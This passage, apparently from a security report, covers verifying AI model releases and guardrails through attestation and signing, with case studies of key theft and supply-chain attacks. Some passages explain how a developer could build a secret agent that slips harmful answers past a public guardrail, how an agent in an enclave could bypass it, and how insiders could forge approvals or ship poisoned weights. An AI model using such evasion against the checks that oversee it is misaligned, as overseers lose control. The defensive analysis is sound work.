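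| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Number of different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

Dated model names are supposed to refer to fixed versions. These results don't show that OpenAI changed the weights of those versions, because a fingerprint may also depend on the hardware and serving software, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint means. But a customer who sees a new fingerprint can't tell whether the model or a graphics chip was replaced. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

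#### Attested serving

A company could solve this by running the model inside an enclave and using remote attestation. The enclave would sign each answer with a key tied to a hardware report that contains digests of the weights and the configuration. The customer could then compare them with D. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), Microsoft's confidential AI service on Azure already has a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

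Attestation would expose an insider who gives one group of users a different prompt, if those users check the answers they receive. A regulator who checks only their own answers would miss it. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation doesn't help against a provider who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. They also note that serving large models this way would take considerable engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist.

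If each fingerprint stood for a configuration that needed approval, gpt-4.1 would have required 223 approvals in two months, or nearly four a day, which is too many for a release manager to examine carefully. The lab could automate approval of routine changes, such as new hardware, and reserve human approval for changes that affect behaviour. An insider could then try to pass off a harmful change as routine, so someone other than the person proposing the change should classify it.

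Outsiders can also check whether a model has been changed, without the company's help, by regularly sending it test questions and comparing the answers. This can reveal accidental changes, but an insider who recognises the questions can make the altered model give the old answers to them.

### Proof that a safeguard ran

A developer can defeat the purpose of an approved safety filter even when attestation shows that the filter checked every answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains this limitation of its own system.

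One system lets the developer of an AI agent keep the agent secret while proving that it uses a public safety filter, or guardrail. A public program containing the guardrail starts inside an enclave, which hashes the program. The developer then loads the secret agent, and every request and answer must pass through the public program. The enclave signs a report that combines the program's hash with a hash of the request and answer, and the user can check the report offline.

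Jin and colleagues tried it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's enclaves. They altered the guardrail's code, the report and the answer in turn, and verification failed every time, as it should. Producing answers and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave. Signing a report took about 100 milliseconds and checking one took 5 milliseconds.

The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small machine that would otherwise have been enough, because the enclave has to hold all of its software in memory. The difference is only about $130 a month. The costs are low partly because the language models ran elsewhere.

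Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can study it, design an agent to produce harmful answers that the guardrail lets through, and keep that agent secret. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid and truthful proof that the guardrail ran.

The guardrail may also fail even if the developer does nothing to weaken it. In the tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Llama Guard and the agent's language model both ran on an outside company's servers, so the attestation covered only the program that sent the text to Llama Guard. The user had to trust the outside company to run the right model.

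The enclave's measurement doesn't cover the agent either, which the developer keeps secret. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the hash. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the developer's secret part to prompts that can't execute code. They also advise users to accept only guardrails that experts consider best practice, and warn developers not to advertise the proof as a guarantee of safety.

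The example lab's D has the same weakness. An engineer who knows the approved configuration's filters could train the model to give harmful answers that the filters don't recognise. To have a chance of finding this, the lab would have to run its safety evaluation on the whole system, including the filters, as well as on the model alone.

### What developers require before release

AI companies decide on releases through reviews and reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. 日本時事新聞 reports that both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage.

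| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | No internet connection during training; monitoring of all frontier-model output |
| Staff use | Employees, with the model able to reach the internet, internal messages and source code | Tests of its behaviour and of how easily monitors can follow it; filters against cyber and biological misuse |
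| Public release | Individuals and organisations | Further safety evaluations and a published report, called a system card; tests by outsiders for the most capable models |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use, as a goal.

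At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group then makes a recommendation, which leadership can approve or reject under the *Preparedness Framework*, and a board committee oversees the release decision. An executive could therefore overrule the group and still issue a valid approval. If an approval like D included a digest of the group's recommendation, an auditor with access to the recommendation itself could see whether this had happened.

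Other developers have made similar commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their shared elements include capability levels that require new safeguards and conditions under which a company would halt a deployment. These are general decision rules, so they don't identify the exact weights or configuration that a company approved.

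None of these companies appears to publish signed approvals that a customer's software could check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions approval by several people for access to unreleased weights, but it doesn't mention signed release approvals. Customers can read a system card, but they can't match it to the digest of the model they are using.

OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. It may skip the update if, for example, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month. If nobody does that review, the model keeps running. A gate that enforced an expiry date would stop the model until someone signed a new approval.

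## How have signing keys been lost or misused?

Every record at the example lab, including each new approval, is only as reliable as the lab's control over its signing keys. Other organisations have lost control of their keys in several ways.

| Case | Where the key was, and who could use it | What it signed | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | With two Taiwanese hardware makers, then also with the attackers | Parts of a sabotage program | A Belarusian antivirus company, almost five months after the earliest known signature |
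| Microsoft, 2023 | In Microsoft's login system for consumers, then also with the attackers | Logins to other people's mailboxes | A customer, a month after the first known intrusion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Within reach of an automated signing job and everything that job ran | Nothing false, as far as OpenAI can tell | OpenAI, within ten days |
| DigiCert, 2026 | With attackers, who collected certificates meant for customers | Malware | An outside researcher, 12 days after the attack began |
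| eMudhra, 2025–2026 | In HSMs, but anyone could work the keys out | A researcher's warning message | The same researcher, after nearly 18 months |

In four of the five cases, someone outside the organisation noticed first.

### Keys stolen from their owners

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Its drivers, programs that run with the highest privileges in Windows, carried valid signatures in the name of the Taiwanese chip maker Realtek. The security company Symantec, in its dossier on the worm, dates the earliest of these signatures to 25 January 2010. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm that June. The certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day, the security company ESET identified a driver signed in the name of JMicron, another Taiwanese chip maker.

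Nobody has publicly established how the keys left the two companies, and the signatures can't show how. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, so some researchers suspected a burglary or a bribed employee.

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The key was used to sign identity tokens for consumer services such as Outlook.com. Anyone who held it could sign a token stating that they had logged in as a particular user, then open that user's mailbox without a password. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, published its investigation of the intrusion in 2024.

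The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft's email service for organisations checked only that a Microsoft key had signed the token, not whether that key was allowed to sign for organisational accounts. The verifier's policy failed, as well as the custody of the key. A cloud company would make the same mistake if it accepted an approval like D from any key belonging to the example lab.

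Microsoft had created the key in 2016. According to the Board, the company stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a large outage, and had no automatic warning about old keys still in use. The US State Department paid for more detailed logs than Microsoft's standard service provided, which let it notice unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June 2023. It told Microsoft the next day. By then the group had taken about 60,000 messages from that department alone.

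Microsoft could not establish how or when the group got the key. In September 2023, it published an explanation that the key had probably been in a copy of a system's memory made when the system crashed in April 2021, and that the group had probably reached that copy through an engineer's account. But Microsoft never found a copy that contained the key, and it corrected its explanation in March 2024. The Board reports that Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key during its creation. Microsoft had not kept logs long enough to trace the theft.

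### A key within reach of an automated job

Companies often let an automated job use their signing key so that employees don't have to sign every new version of a program by hand. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how such a job exposed the certificate that identifies the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex. On 31 March 2026, the job that signs these applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. Attackers had hijacked the library maintainer's account, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

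OpenAI traced the exposure to two mistakes in the job's settings. The job referred to a component by a floating tag, a version label that can later point to different code, instead of by the digest of the exact code. It also had no minimum age for new packages. A wait of a few days would have given others time to find the malicious version first.

OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the signing material, based on when the malicious code ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. It found no malware signed in its name and no changes to its published software. It still treated the certificate as compromised, hired an outside forensics firm, and replaced the certificate.

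Part of the evidence came from notarisation, a check that Mac applications normally go through, in which Apple scans the signed program and records that it passed. OpenAI reviewed every notarisation under the old certificate and found only ones it expected. The review would have missed a program that a thief signed but never sent to Apple, although macOS blocks such programs unless the user overrides the warning.

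The precaution required everyone with one of these applications on a Mac to update it by 8 May, after which older versions would lose support and might stop working. OpenAI allowed about a month before revoking the certificate because revocation could block new downloads and first launches of its genuine applications.

An insider who could edit the job, or choose the components it used, would have had the same opportunity as the attackers who poisoned Axios. The insider may not need to copy the key, because the job will sign whatever it builds, as happened in different ways at the software suppliers SolarWinds and TanStack.

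### Certificates obtained through a support desk

An attacker can also get a valid certificate in a company's name without touching that company's keys. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) quotes an incident report on such a case from DigiCert, one of the world's largest certificate authorities. On 2 April 2026, someone posing as a customer sent DigiCert's support desk malware disguised as a screenshot. Security software blocked it four times. The support analyst, whose job included opening customers' files, kept trying to open it, and the fifth attempt infected the computer, according to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*.

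DigiCert contained that infection within a day. But the attackers had also infected a second computer, which had no working security sensor, and stayed on it for ten days, heise's *After malware attack* reports.

Support analysts could view an account as the customer saw it. They couldn't place or manage orders, but they could see the initialisation codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. A code and an approved order were enough to generate and collect the certificate. The attackers collected certificates in the names of real companies, including the computer maker Lenovo.

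They used the certificates to sign malware, which helped it avoid Windows' warnings about unknown programs. *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* (Antipov, 2026) attributes the theft to GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese group that has signed its malware with at least 75 certificates since 2024.

DigiCert linked 27 certificates to the attack. Outsiders had reported 11 of them after finding them on malware, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. It revoked another 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. According to SecurityWeek, DigiCert had finished all the revocations by 17 April. The company said it was lucky that a researcher had reported the misuse and pressed its support team about it, and that otherwise the theft "might still be running today". *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026), a public notice DigiCert issued the following month,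 mentioned only a limited number of certificates that the company had misissued and quickly revoked.

A dishonest support analyst could have obtained a signing identity in a customer's name without any malware. Analysts' access to the portal looked read-only, but it showed them the codes that made this possible. DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff. The example lab's customers can protect themselves by accepting W and D only from the exact public keys they expect, rather than from any certificate that carries the lab's name.

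### Eight keys cut to one byte

eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, generated its keys in HSMs, and nobody had to steal them. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) explains what went wrong, based on the company's own incident report.

On 30 April 2025, eMudhra held a key ceremony, a formal procedure for creating important keys, and generated 16 keys for intermediate authorities, which issue certificates to customers on behalf of a main authority that browsers trust. The company planned to move the keys to another manufacturer's HSMs at its American and European sites. HSMs from different manufacturers exchange keys only in limited ways, so its operations team had written a Python script for the transfer. That day's transfer was a practice run, and the company had approved an exception to switch off a certified security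 mode on the first HSM.

1. The script encrypted each key for transport and decrypted it again.
2. It then read each private key from the HSM into the memory of the ceremony computer and rebuilt the key from that copy.
3. For eight keys, all for elliptic-curve signatures, one line of the script kept only the first byte of the secret number.
4. Each rebuilt key had almost the same label as the original, and the company had the shortened version certified.

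A proper key of this kind is a random 384-bit number, while a single byte has only 256 possible values. As in Ed25519, the public key is [a]B, where a is the secret number and B is a publicly known point. Anyone could therefore take the public key from a certificate and calculate [1]B, [2]B, [3]B and so on until one matched. *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026) reports that this took less than a second. The Hacker News recovered all eight keys, which ranged from 4 to 237.

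An attacker with one of the six keys for website certificates could have impersonated any website and perhaps read or altered its traffic (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). The other two keys belonged to code-signing authorities.

Even so, every signature verified, because the number 4 satisfies the signature equations as well as a long random number does. Nobody at the ceremony tested the keys' strength or compared the certified keys with those the HSM had first generated. The certificates then passed automated format checks and two cycles of WebTrust, an audit scheme for certificate authorities.

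eMudhra had an early warning. On 29 May 2025, it published revocation lists for six of the eight authorities, with signatures that did not match their certificates. According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), another certificate authority, Sectigo, reported the problem on 3 June, but eMudhra's email filter quarantined the message. After a second message, eMudhra blamed an incorrect key setting and signed the lists again with the keys that matched the certificates. Those were the weak keys. It also introduced an automatic check that each new signature verifies, which the weak keys would pass every time.

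A researcher known only as Wayne reported the weak keys on 17 October 2026 and, as proof, signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of them. Chrome blocked the six authorities for websites within 1 hour and 40 minutes of receiving the report, and Firefox did so within three hours, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). Public logs contained no website certificates from these six authorities, so attackers could not have used such a certificate against browsers that require logging. Code-signing certificates don't have to appear in those logs, so their absence would be much weaker evidence that attackers had not used one.

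Five days after Wayne's report, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global market for website certificates.

The other eight keys from the ceremony used RSA, an older type of signature. On 19 October, eMudhra said the fault had not affected them because a different part of the script handled them. In November, eMudhra found that the script had read them out of the HSM too. The script had not shortened them, but their secret parts had been in the ceremony computer's ordinary memory, and eMudhra could not reliably determine from the surviving logs and files what happened to them there. It said it "cannot positively demonstrate" that it had followed its own rules, and revoked those eight authorities as well, although it had no evidence that anyone had copied the keys.

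### Audits of custody are attestations too

An auditor's report on key custody is itself an attestation. Its subject is a set of certificate authorities, which a WebTrust report normally identifies by the digests of their certificates. The audit firm signs the claim that the company's controls met certain criteria over a certain period. The two audits of eMudhra could therefore identify the right certificates and still miss that the keys behind them were useless.

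The auditors signed, but nobody had compared the public key in the HSM with the one in the certificate. That comparison would have exposed the fault on the day of the ceremony. Instead, a stranger found it from public certificates, without seeing the company's paperwork. A customer who relies on an audit of the example lab's keys should ask which facts the auditor tested directly and which came from the lab's records, especially if the custodian wrote those records.

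eMudhra has since appointed KPMG as an independent reviewer, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). KPMG may learn more than the earlier auditors, but it will have the same trouble with the RSA keys if the evidence of how the company handled them no longer exists.

eMudhra attributes the weak keys to its script and procedures, and nobody has suggested sabotage. But a malicious custodian could have written the same line deliberately and called it a bug. A careful custodian would also have chosen keys that were harder to find. If a program derives a key from a long secret phrase, the public key looks random to everyone else, and only someone who knows the phrase can calculate the private key. Wayne's method would not have found it, nor would any other test of the public key. Assurance has to come from the ceremony itself, with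 people outside the custodian's team choosing the software and watching it run.

### What HSMs prevent

An HSM makes a key hard to copy, so it would have hindered the thefts in the Stuxnet and Microsoft cases. Microsoft later moved the keys that sign its identity tokens into HSMs and automated their replacement.

This protection depends on how the owner sets up the device. Companies need backups and sometimes change suppliers, so many HSMs let authorised staff export a key in encrypted form. According to eMudhra, its HSMs worked correctly throughout, and the script could still read the private keys. Some HSMs can sign a report stating that a key originated inside the device and can't leave it. Such a report should have revealed that the keys eMudhra certified were rebuilt copies. The example lab could publish these reports for the keys behind W and D.

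An HSM also does little against someone who can send it requests. In 2011, intruders took over the certificate servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs, and the intruders used the servers to request signatures without removing the keys. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the break-in, found that the intruders had also tampered with logs on the same servers.

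A signing oracle is a service that signs whatever it receives. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* argues that attackers on Windows often don't need to steal keys, partly because careless publishers run signing oracles. An HSM typically receives only a digest, so it can't check whether the digest belongs to the tested weights or to a poisoned copy.

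The software around the HSM could refuse to sign W until a separate system confirms the digest from the end of training, and could limit each key to one type of record. It should also send a copy of every request to a log that neither the custodian nor the administrator can edit. If someone uses a stolen account for an hour, the HSM limits the damage to the signatures made in that hour, and the log shows which ones to examine. The lab would have no such record of signatures made with a copied key.

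### Revoking a lost key

When an owner loses control of a key, the certificate authority can revoke the key's certificate, which tells checkers to stop accepting it. This is fairly simple for websites, since a browser only needs to know whether it can trust the site now. But people check signed files for years, and many signatures made with a stolen key may be genuine. The revocation of a code-signing certificate therefore includes a date, and checkers can still accept signatures that an outside timestamp proves existed before then.

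The right revocation date is the moment the owner lost control of the key, which is often unknown. DigiCert set the revocation date of the certificates it identified to the day it issued them, which invalidated all their signatures. That was sensible for certificates that attackers had collected, but it would harm a company that had used a certificate honestly for a year before a theft, because its genuine signatures would fail too. Microsoft's investigators would have struggled to choose a date, because the key dated from 2016, the intrusion occurred in 2023, and they had no evidence of when the theft happened.

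Suppose the example lab discovers in June that someone has been misusing the release manager's key, and that the first suspicious record dates from 20 April. If the lab revokes the key from that date, D stays valid because the release manager signed it on 12 March. But if the misuse started in February, the insider may have signed a false approval on 1 March, obtained a timestamp and kept the record for later. That approval would stay valid too. Revoking the key from 1 February instead would invalidate both the false approval and D, and the lab would have to review D and sign it again with a new key.

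A dishonest custodian can also exploit the choice of date. After signing a false record, the custodian can argue for a date just after the signature, so that the record remains valid. If a genuine approval turns out badly, the custodian can disown the signature by claiming that someone stole the key the week before. Somebody else should therefore set the date, using logs and timestamps that the custodian couldn't have altered.

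If a key's owner can't list the false signatures made with it, checkers may have to reject every signature from that key. After the DigiNotar break-in, Mozilla (2011) removed the company's root certificate from its software because the full extent of the compromise was unknown. Every website with a DigiNotar certificate then had to find another supplier.

Revocations also have to reach the programs that check signatures. Browsers blocked eMudhra's weak authorities quickly because they regularly download their own lists of revoked certificates. Many other programs don't use revocation information and needed software updates to block them, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a page published by the Mozilla cryptography engineer Dennis Jackson. The cloud company can avoid this problem for the lab's records by adding revoked keys to the list of withdrawn approvals that its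 gate checks.

Customers may resist having their certificates revoked. In 2024, DigiCert found a fault in how it had confirmed customers' control of their web domains, and planned to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. A customer asked a court for a temporary restraining order, and after talks with browser makers and others, DigiCert extended the deadline to 120 hours, as Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* (2024) records. At an AI company, pressure to delay revocation could come from an executive who doesn't want a popular model to go offline.

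Certificates that expire sooner limit how long a thief can make new signatures. In early 2026, the industry reduced the maximum lifetime of public code-signing certificates from 39 months to 459 days, according to DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025). But expiry doesn't invalidate old signatures. The Realtek certificate used to sign Stuxnet's drivers expired in June 2010, but the signatures had timestamps from that January, so expiry alone did not stop them from verifying.

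### What a malicious custodian could do at the example lab

The evaluation team uses keyless signing, so the custodian for E is whoever administers the team's account. None of the three custodians would need to break any cryptography.

| Record | Custodian | What they could have signed | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Keeper of the release key | Other weights under the name "version 1.0" | E and D, which refer to the tested weights and the original W |
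| E | Administrator of the evaluation account | Any score for the real weights | A second run of the test |
| D | Keeper of the release manager's key | An approval that nobody gave | The release manager and the head of safety, if someone asks them |

If customers check all three records, the custodian of W's key has the least freedom to misuse it, because a record for a poisoned copy of the weights would match neither E nor D.

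The administrator of the evaluation account could reset its login and sign a false score within a few minutes. The certificate would then expire, so revoking it would achieve nothing, but the false record would keep its valid timestamp. The lab would have to tell customers to reject everything the account signed during that period. The team might notice the reset. Sigstore's public log would also contain an entry for the signature, but someone would have to look for it.

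The key for D is the most dangerous of the three because its custodian could misuse it while leaving W and E untouched. The custodian could approve the real weights, with their real score, in a serving configuration that has no safety filters. Every digest would match, D's only signature would come from the expected key, and the record would not show that the two named approvers had never seen D. To check for this, the company could phone both approvers before the first launch, using numbers it already had.

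The lab can make this harder by giving the three jobs to different people. Someone who holds both HSM keys can produce a matching W and D for poisoned weights and then needs only a false E. An administrator who can also reset the evaluation account could produce all three alone. Splitting a key among several people would prevent any one of them from using it alone.

Separate custodians would still be little help if they all signed whatever the lab's release software sent them. An engineer who controlled that software could replace the weights before it computed the digest, and the custodians would unknowingly sign the digest of the replaced weights.

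## How have trusted release systems come to sign malicious software?

Attackers have several times got software companies and open-source projects to sign malicious software. They changed the software before the genuine release process signed it, so they did not need to break a signature scheme or copy a key.

### SolarWinds: clean source code, altered build

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Hackers broke into the company's systems in 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. That autumn they tested whether they could add harmless code to Orion without anyone noticing. In February 2020 they installed a program on the server that built Orion from its source code.

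The program waited until the server began to build Orion, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. The security company CrowdStrike analysed it in January 2021 and found that it first checked whether the original file was exactly the version the attackers expected. The check avoided build errors that might have made an engineer look more closely.

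SolarWinds then signed the infected updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded them from March 2020 onwards. The attackers followed up at far fewer of these customers, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. Engineers who reread the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. If the build server had also produced a provenance record, the record would have named the stored source code, even though the server had compiled something else.

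FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, found the backdoor in December 2020 after its staff asked why an employee's account had a second phone registered for logins. The employee knew nothing about the phone. By then the infected updates had been circulating for more than eight months.

### xz: a maintainer with a hidden purpose

The attackers at SolarWinds had to hide from the company's engineers. In the xz case, the attacker was one of the project's two maintainers. xz is a compression tool in almost every Linux system, and a volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it alone for years. The programmer Russ Cox compiled a detailed timeline in 2024, from which these are the main events:

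| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Someone using the name Jia Tan sends the project a first small, harmless improvement |
| April to June 2022 | Accounts with almost no other history complain about slow progress and press Collin to add a maintainer |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan can now add code to the project directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan signs and publishes version 5.6.0, with a backdoor |
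| 9 March 2024 | Version 5.6.1 hides errors that the backdoor had caused in a testing tool |
| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, makes the backdoor public |

Collin had told the people who complained that he had long-term mental health problems, that xz was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Investigators now generally assume that the accounts that complained belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan.

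Most of the xz backdoor's code sat in the public repository, disguised as damaged files for testing compression. The instructions that put this code into the finished program were only in the release archive, the package of source files that Jia Tan prepared and signed. Linux distributions usually build xz from that archive. Such archives routinely contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so the difference didn't look suspicious.

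On an affected machine, the backdoor let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard remote login service. It accepted only commands signed with the attacker's key, so nobody else could find it by sending test commands. Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same method in a 2022 proof to hide a backdoor in a classifier.

Freund found the backdoor by accident. He develops the database PostgreSQL and was measuring small differences in its speed, which required an otherwise idle machine. He noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and that each login took about half a second longer than it should. He also remembered odd errors from the testing tool, and he traced both problems to xz. The infected versions had reached test editions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but hardly any of the stable editions that companies run on their servers. They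 might well have reached those too if the attacker's code had run faster.

The Jia Tan case is the closest public example of a planted insider. Jia Tan was an authorized signer who signed knowingly and apparently freely, with a key that nobody else had used. There was no stolen account, and nobody was deceived about which files carried the signature. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, although the operation's patience led many researchers to suspect a state. Planting someone like this at an AI company would be harder because the company meets its employees and checks their identities. Those checks would help less against an employee who joined honestly and was later recruited by an outsider.

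### TanStack: valid provenance for 84 malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. TanStack is a popular collection of open-source tools for building websites. The attack took about six minutes, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The malicious versions stole credentials from anyone who installed them. Each had a valid provenance attestation that named TanStack's real repository and release job.

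The attackers began without any stolen password or key. SLSA explains that they combined three weaknesses in the project's automated jobs:

1. One job tested changes that outsiders had proposed, but ran the outsiders' code with the project's own privileges. Anyone could therefore run code inside the project by proposing a change.
2. The jobs shared a cache, a store of components that saves downloading them again. The job that ran outsiders' code could write to this cache, and the release job later read from it.
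3. During a release, the build steps ran on the machine that held the project's identity token. Malicious components from the cache took the token and used it to publish packages.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the poisoned cache went unused for eight hours, until a maintainer made an ordinary change that started a release. The tests failed, so the release job never reached its own publishing step, but the attackers' code published the packages anyway.

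Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, but by then the malware had begun to spread through the accounts of people who installed it. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 packages, including the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack admitted the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the tests.

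One of the attackers' preparatory changes listed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as its author. Anyone can write any name in the author field, so a lab whose AI agents write code can't rely on that field to tell which changes its agents made. It should check the credentials used to make each change instead.

### Did the attackers defeat SLSA Build Level 3?

According to Unit 42, no earlier worm on record had spread through npm with valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA's maintainers replied that the attestations were valid but the build platform had only reached Level 2. The levels describe how far a customer can trust the provenance:

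| Build level | What it requires | Who could still falsify the provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps without a signature | Almost anyone who handles the package |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Anyone who can influence the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and from the signing identity | Whoever controls the build service |

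Level 2 helps against an impostor who uploads a package with a familiar name, because the impostor can't get provenance from the genuine repository. But the build steps have access to the signing identity, so malicious code that gets into one step can obtain a valid signature for any package.

At Level 3, a separate part of the service watches the build and signs the record, and the build steps can't reach that part. Malicious code can still spoil the build it runs in, but it can't take the signing identity and use it on something else, or alter the record of where the source code came from. The specification also forbids one build from placing false entries in another's cache or leaving anything behind that affects a later build. TanStack's platform allowed all of this, so it had no Level 3 isolation for the attackers to break through, and the maintainers are right on the text of the specification.

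They also concede several limits in their reply. SLSA doesn't cover the first weakness, the job that ran outsiders' code with the project's privileges. On GitHub, developers usually reach Level 3 by using a shared release job instead of writing their own, which shifts trust to whoever controls the shared job. If the source code is malicious, an isolated service will still record the build accurately and sign the record.

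The attestation also includes only the builder's identity, not its level, so the customer's verifier policy has to list the builders it accepts and the level each has reached. If a security company's research team got TanStack's level wrong, many customers probably would too.

Protecting the signing identity alone would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the stolen token could both obtain a signing certificate and log in to npm. If the platform had guarded only the first use, the malware could still have published packages without valid provenance, and developers who never check provenance would have installed them. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the problem recurred that August, with ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance.

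### Red Hat and LiteLLM: stolen accounts inside the process

Attackers who control an employee's account do not need these technical weaknesses. On 1 June 2026, someone used the GitHub account of an employee at Red Hat, a large Linux company, to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages. Unit 42 explains that the attacker added changes outside the projects' normal history, so they never went through code review, and then started the genuine release jobs. The provenance was accurate because those jobs had built the packages. A dishonest employee with the same access could have done this too.

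In the sample that Unit 42 analysed, the main file had grown from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes. A simple comparison with the previous version would have shown that something was wrong, but checking the signature could not have.

LiteLLM is an open-source program that developers use to send requests to many companies' AI models. LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version. The company had recently strengthened that pipeline because attackers had compromised LiteLLM in March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes a separate repository for releases, publishing without long-lived credentials, and signatures on release images.

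*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a key that the company had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the key from public view but forgot to revoke it. It gave access to an internal platform for AI agents, where the attackers found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The agents needed a token only to propose changes to code, but this one gave full control of every repository. The attackers used it to collect two engineers' tokens.

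The attackers first proposed a change to the release settings through the normal process. When they failed to get it approved, they used the owner's powers to switch off the restriction. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that they pointed the release system at Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm.

A LiteLLM release normally needs one engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. The week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attackers remove the rule anyway, and think the attackers used the engineers'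 tokens to attract less attention.

The attackers deleted the records of the release about 15 minutes after publishing it. An outside researcher reported the malware 12 minutes later, and PyPI, the public registry for Python software, blocked it after another 77 minutes. By then people had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to a count by the security company Wiz reported in Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which makes it harder to steal the key, but in October the attackers could use the pipeline to sign for them.

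### Which counter-measures would have worked?

No single measure would have stopped all five attacks.

| Counter-measure | Where it would have helped | Where it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated builder | TanStack; it would also have made SolarWinds harder | xz, Red Hat, LiteLLM |
| Policy on source and review | Red Hat; LiteLLM, if the provenance named the repository the code came from | SolarWinds and TanStack, whose reviewed source was clean; xz |
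| Independent build from the genuine source | SolarWinds, TanStack, LiteLLM | Red Hat, if the rebuilder used the attacker's changes; partly xz |
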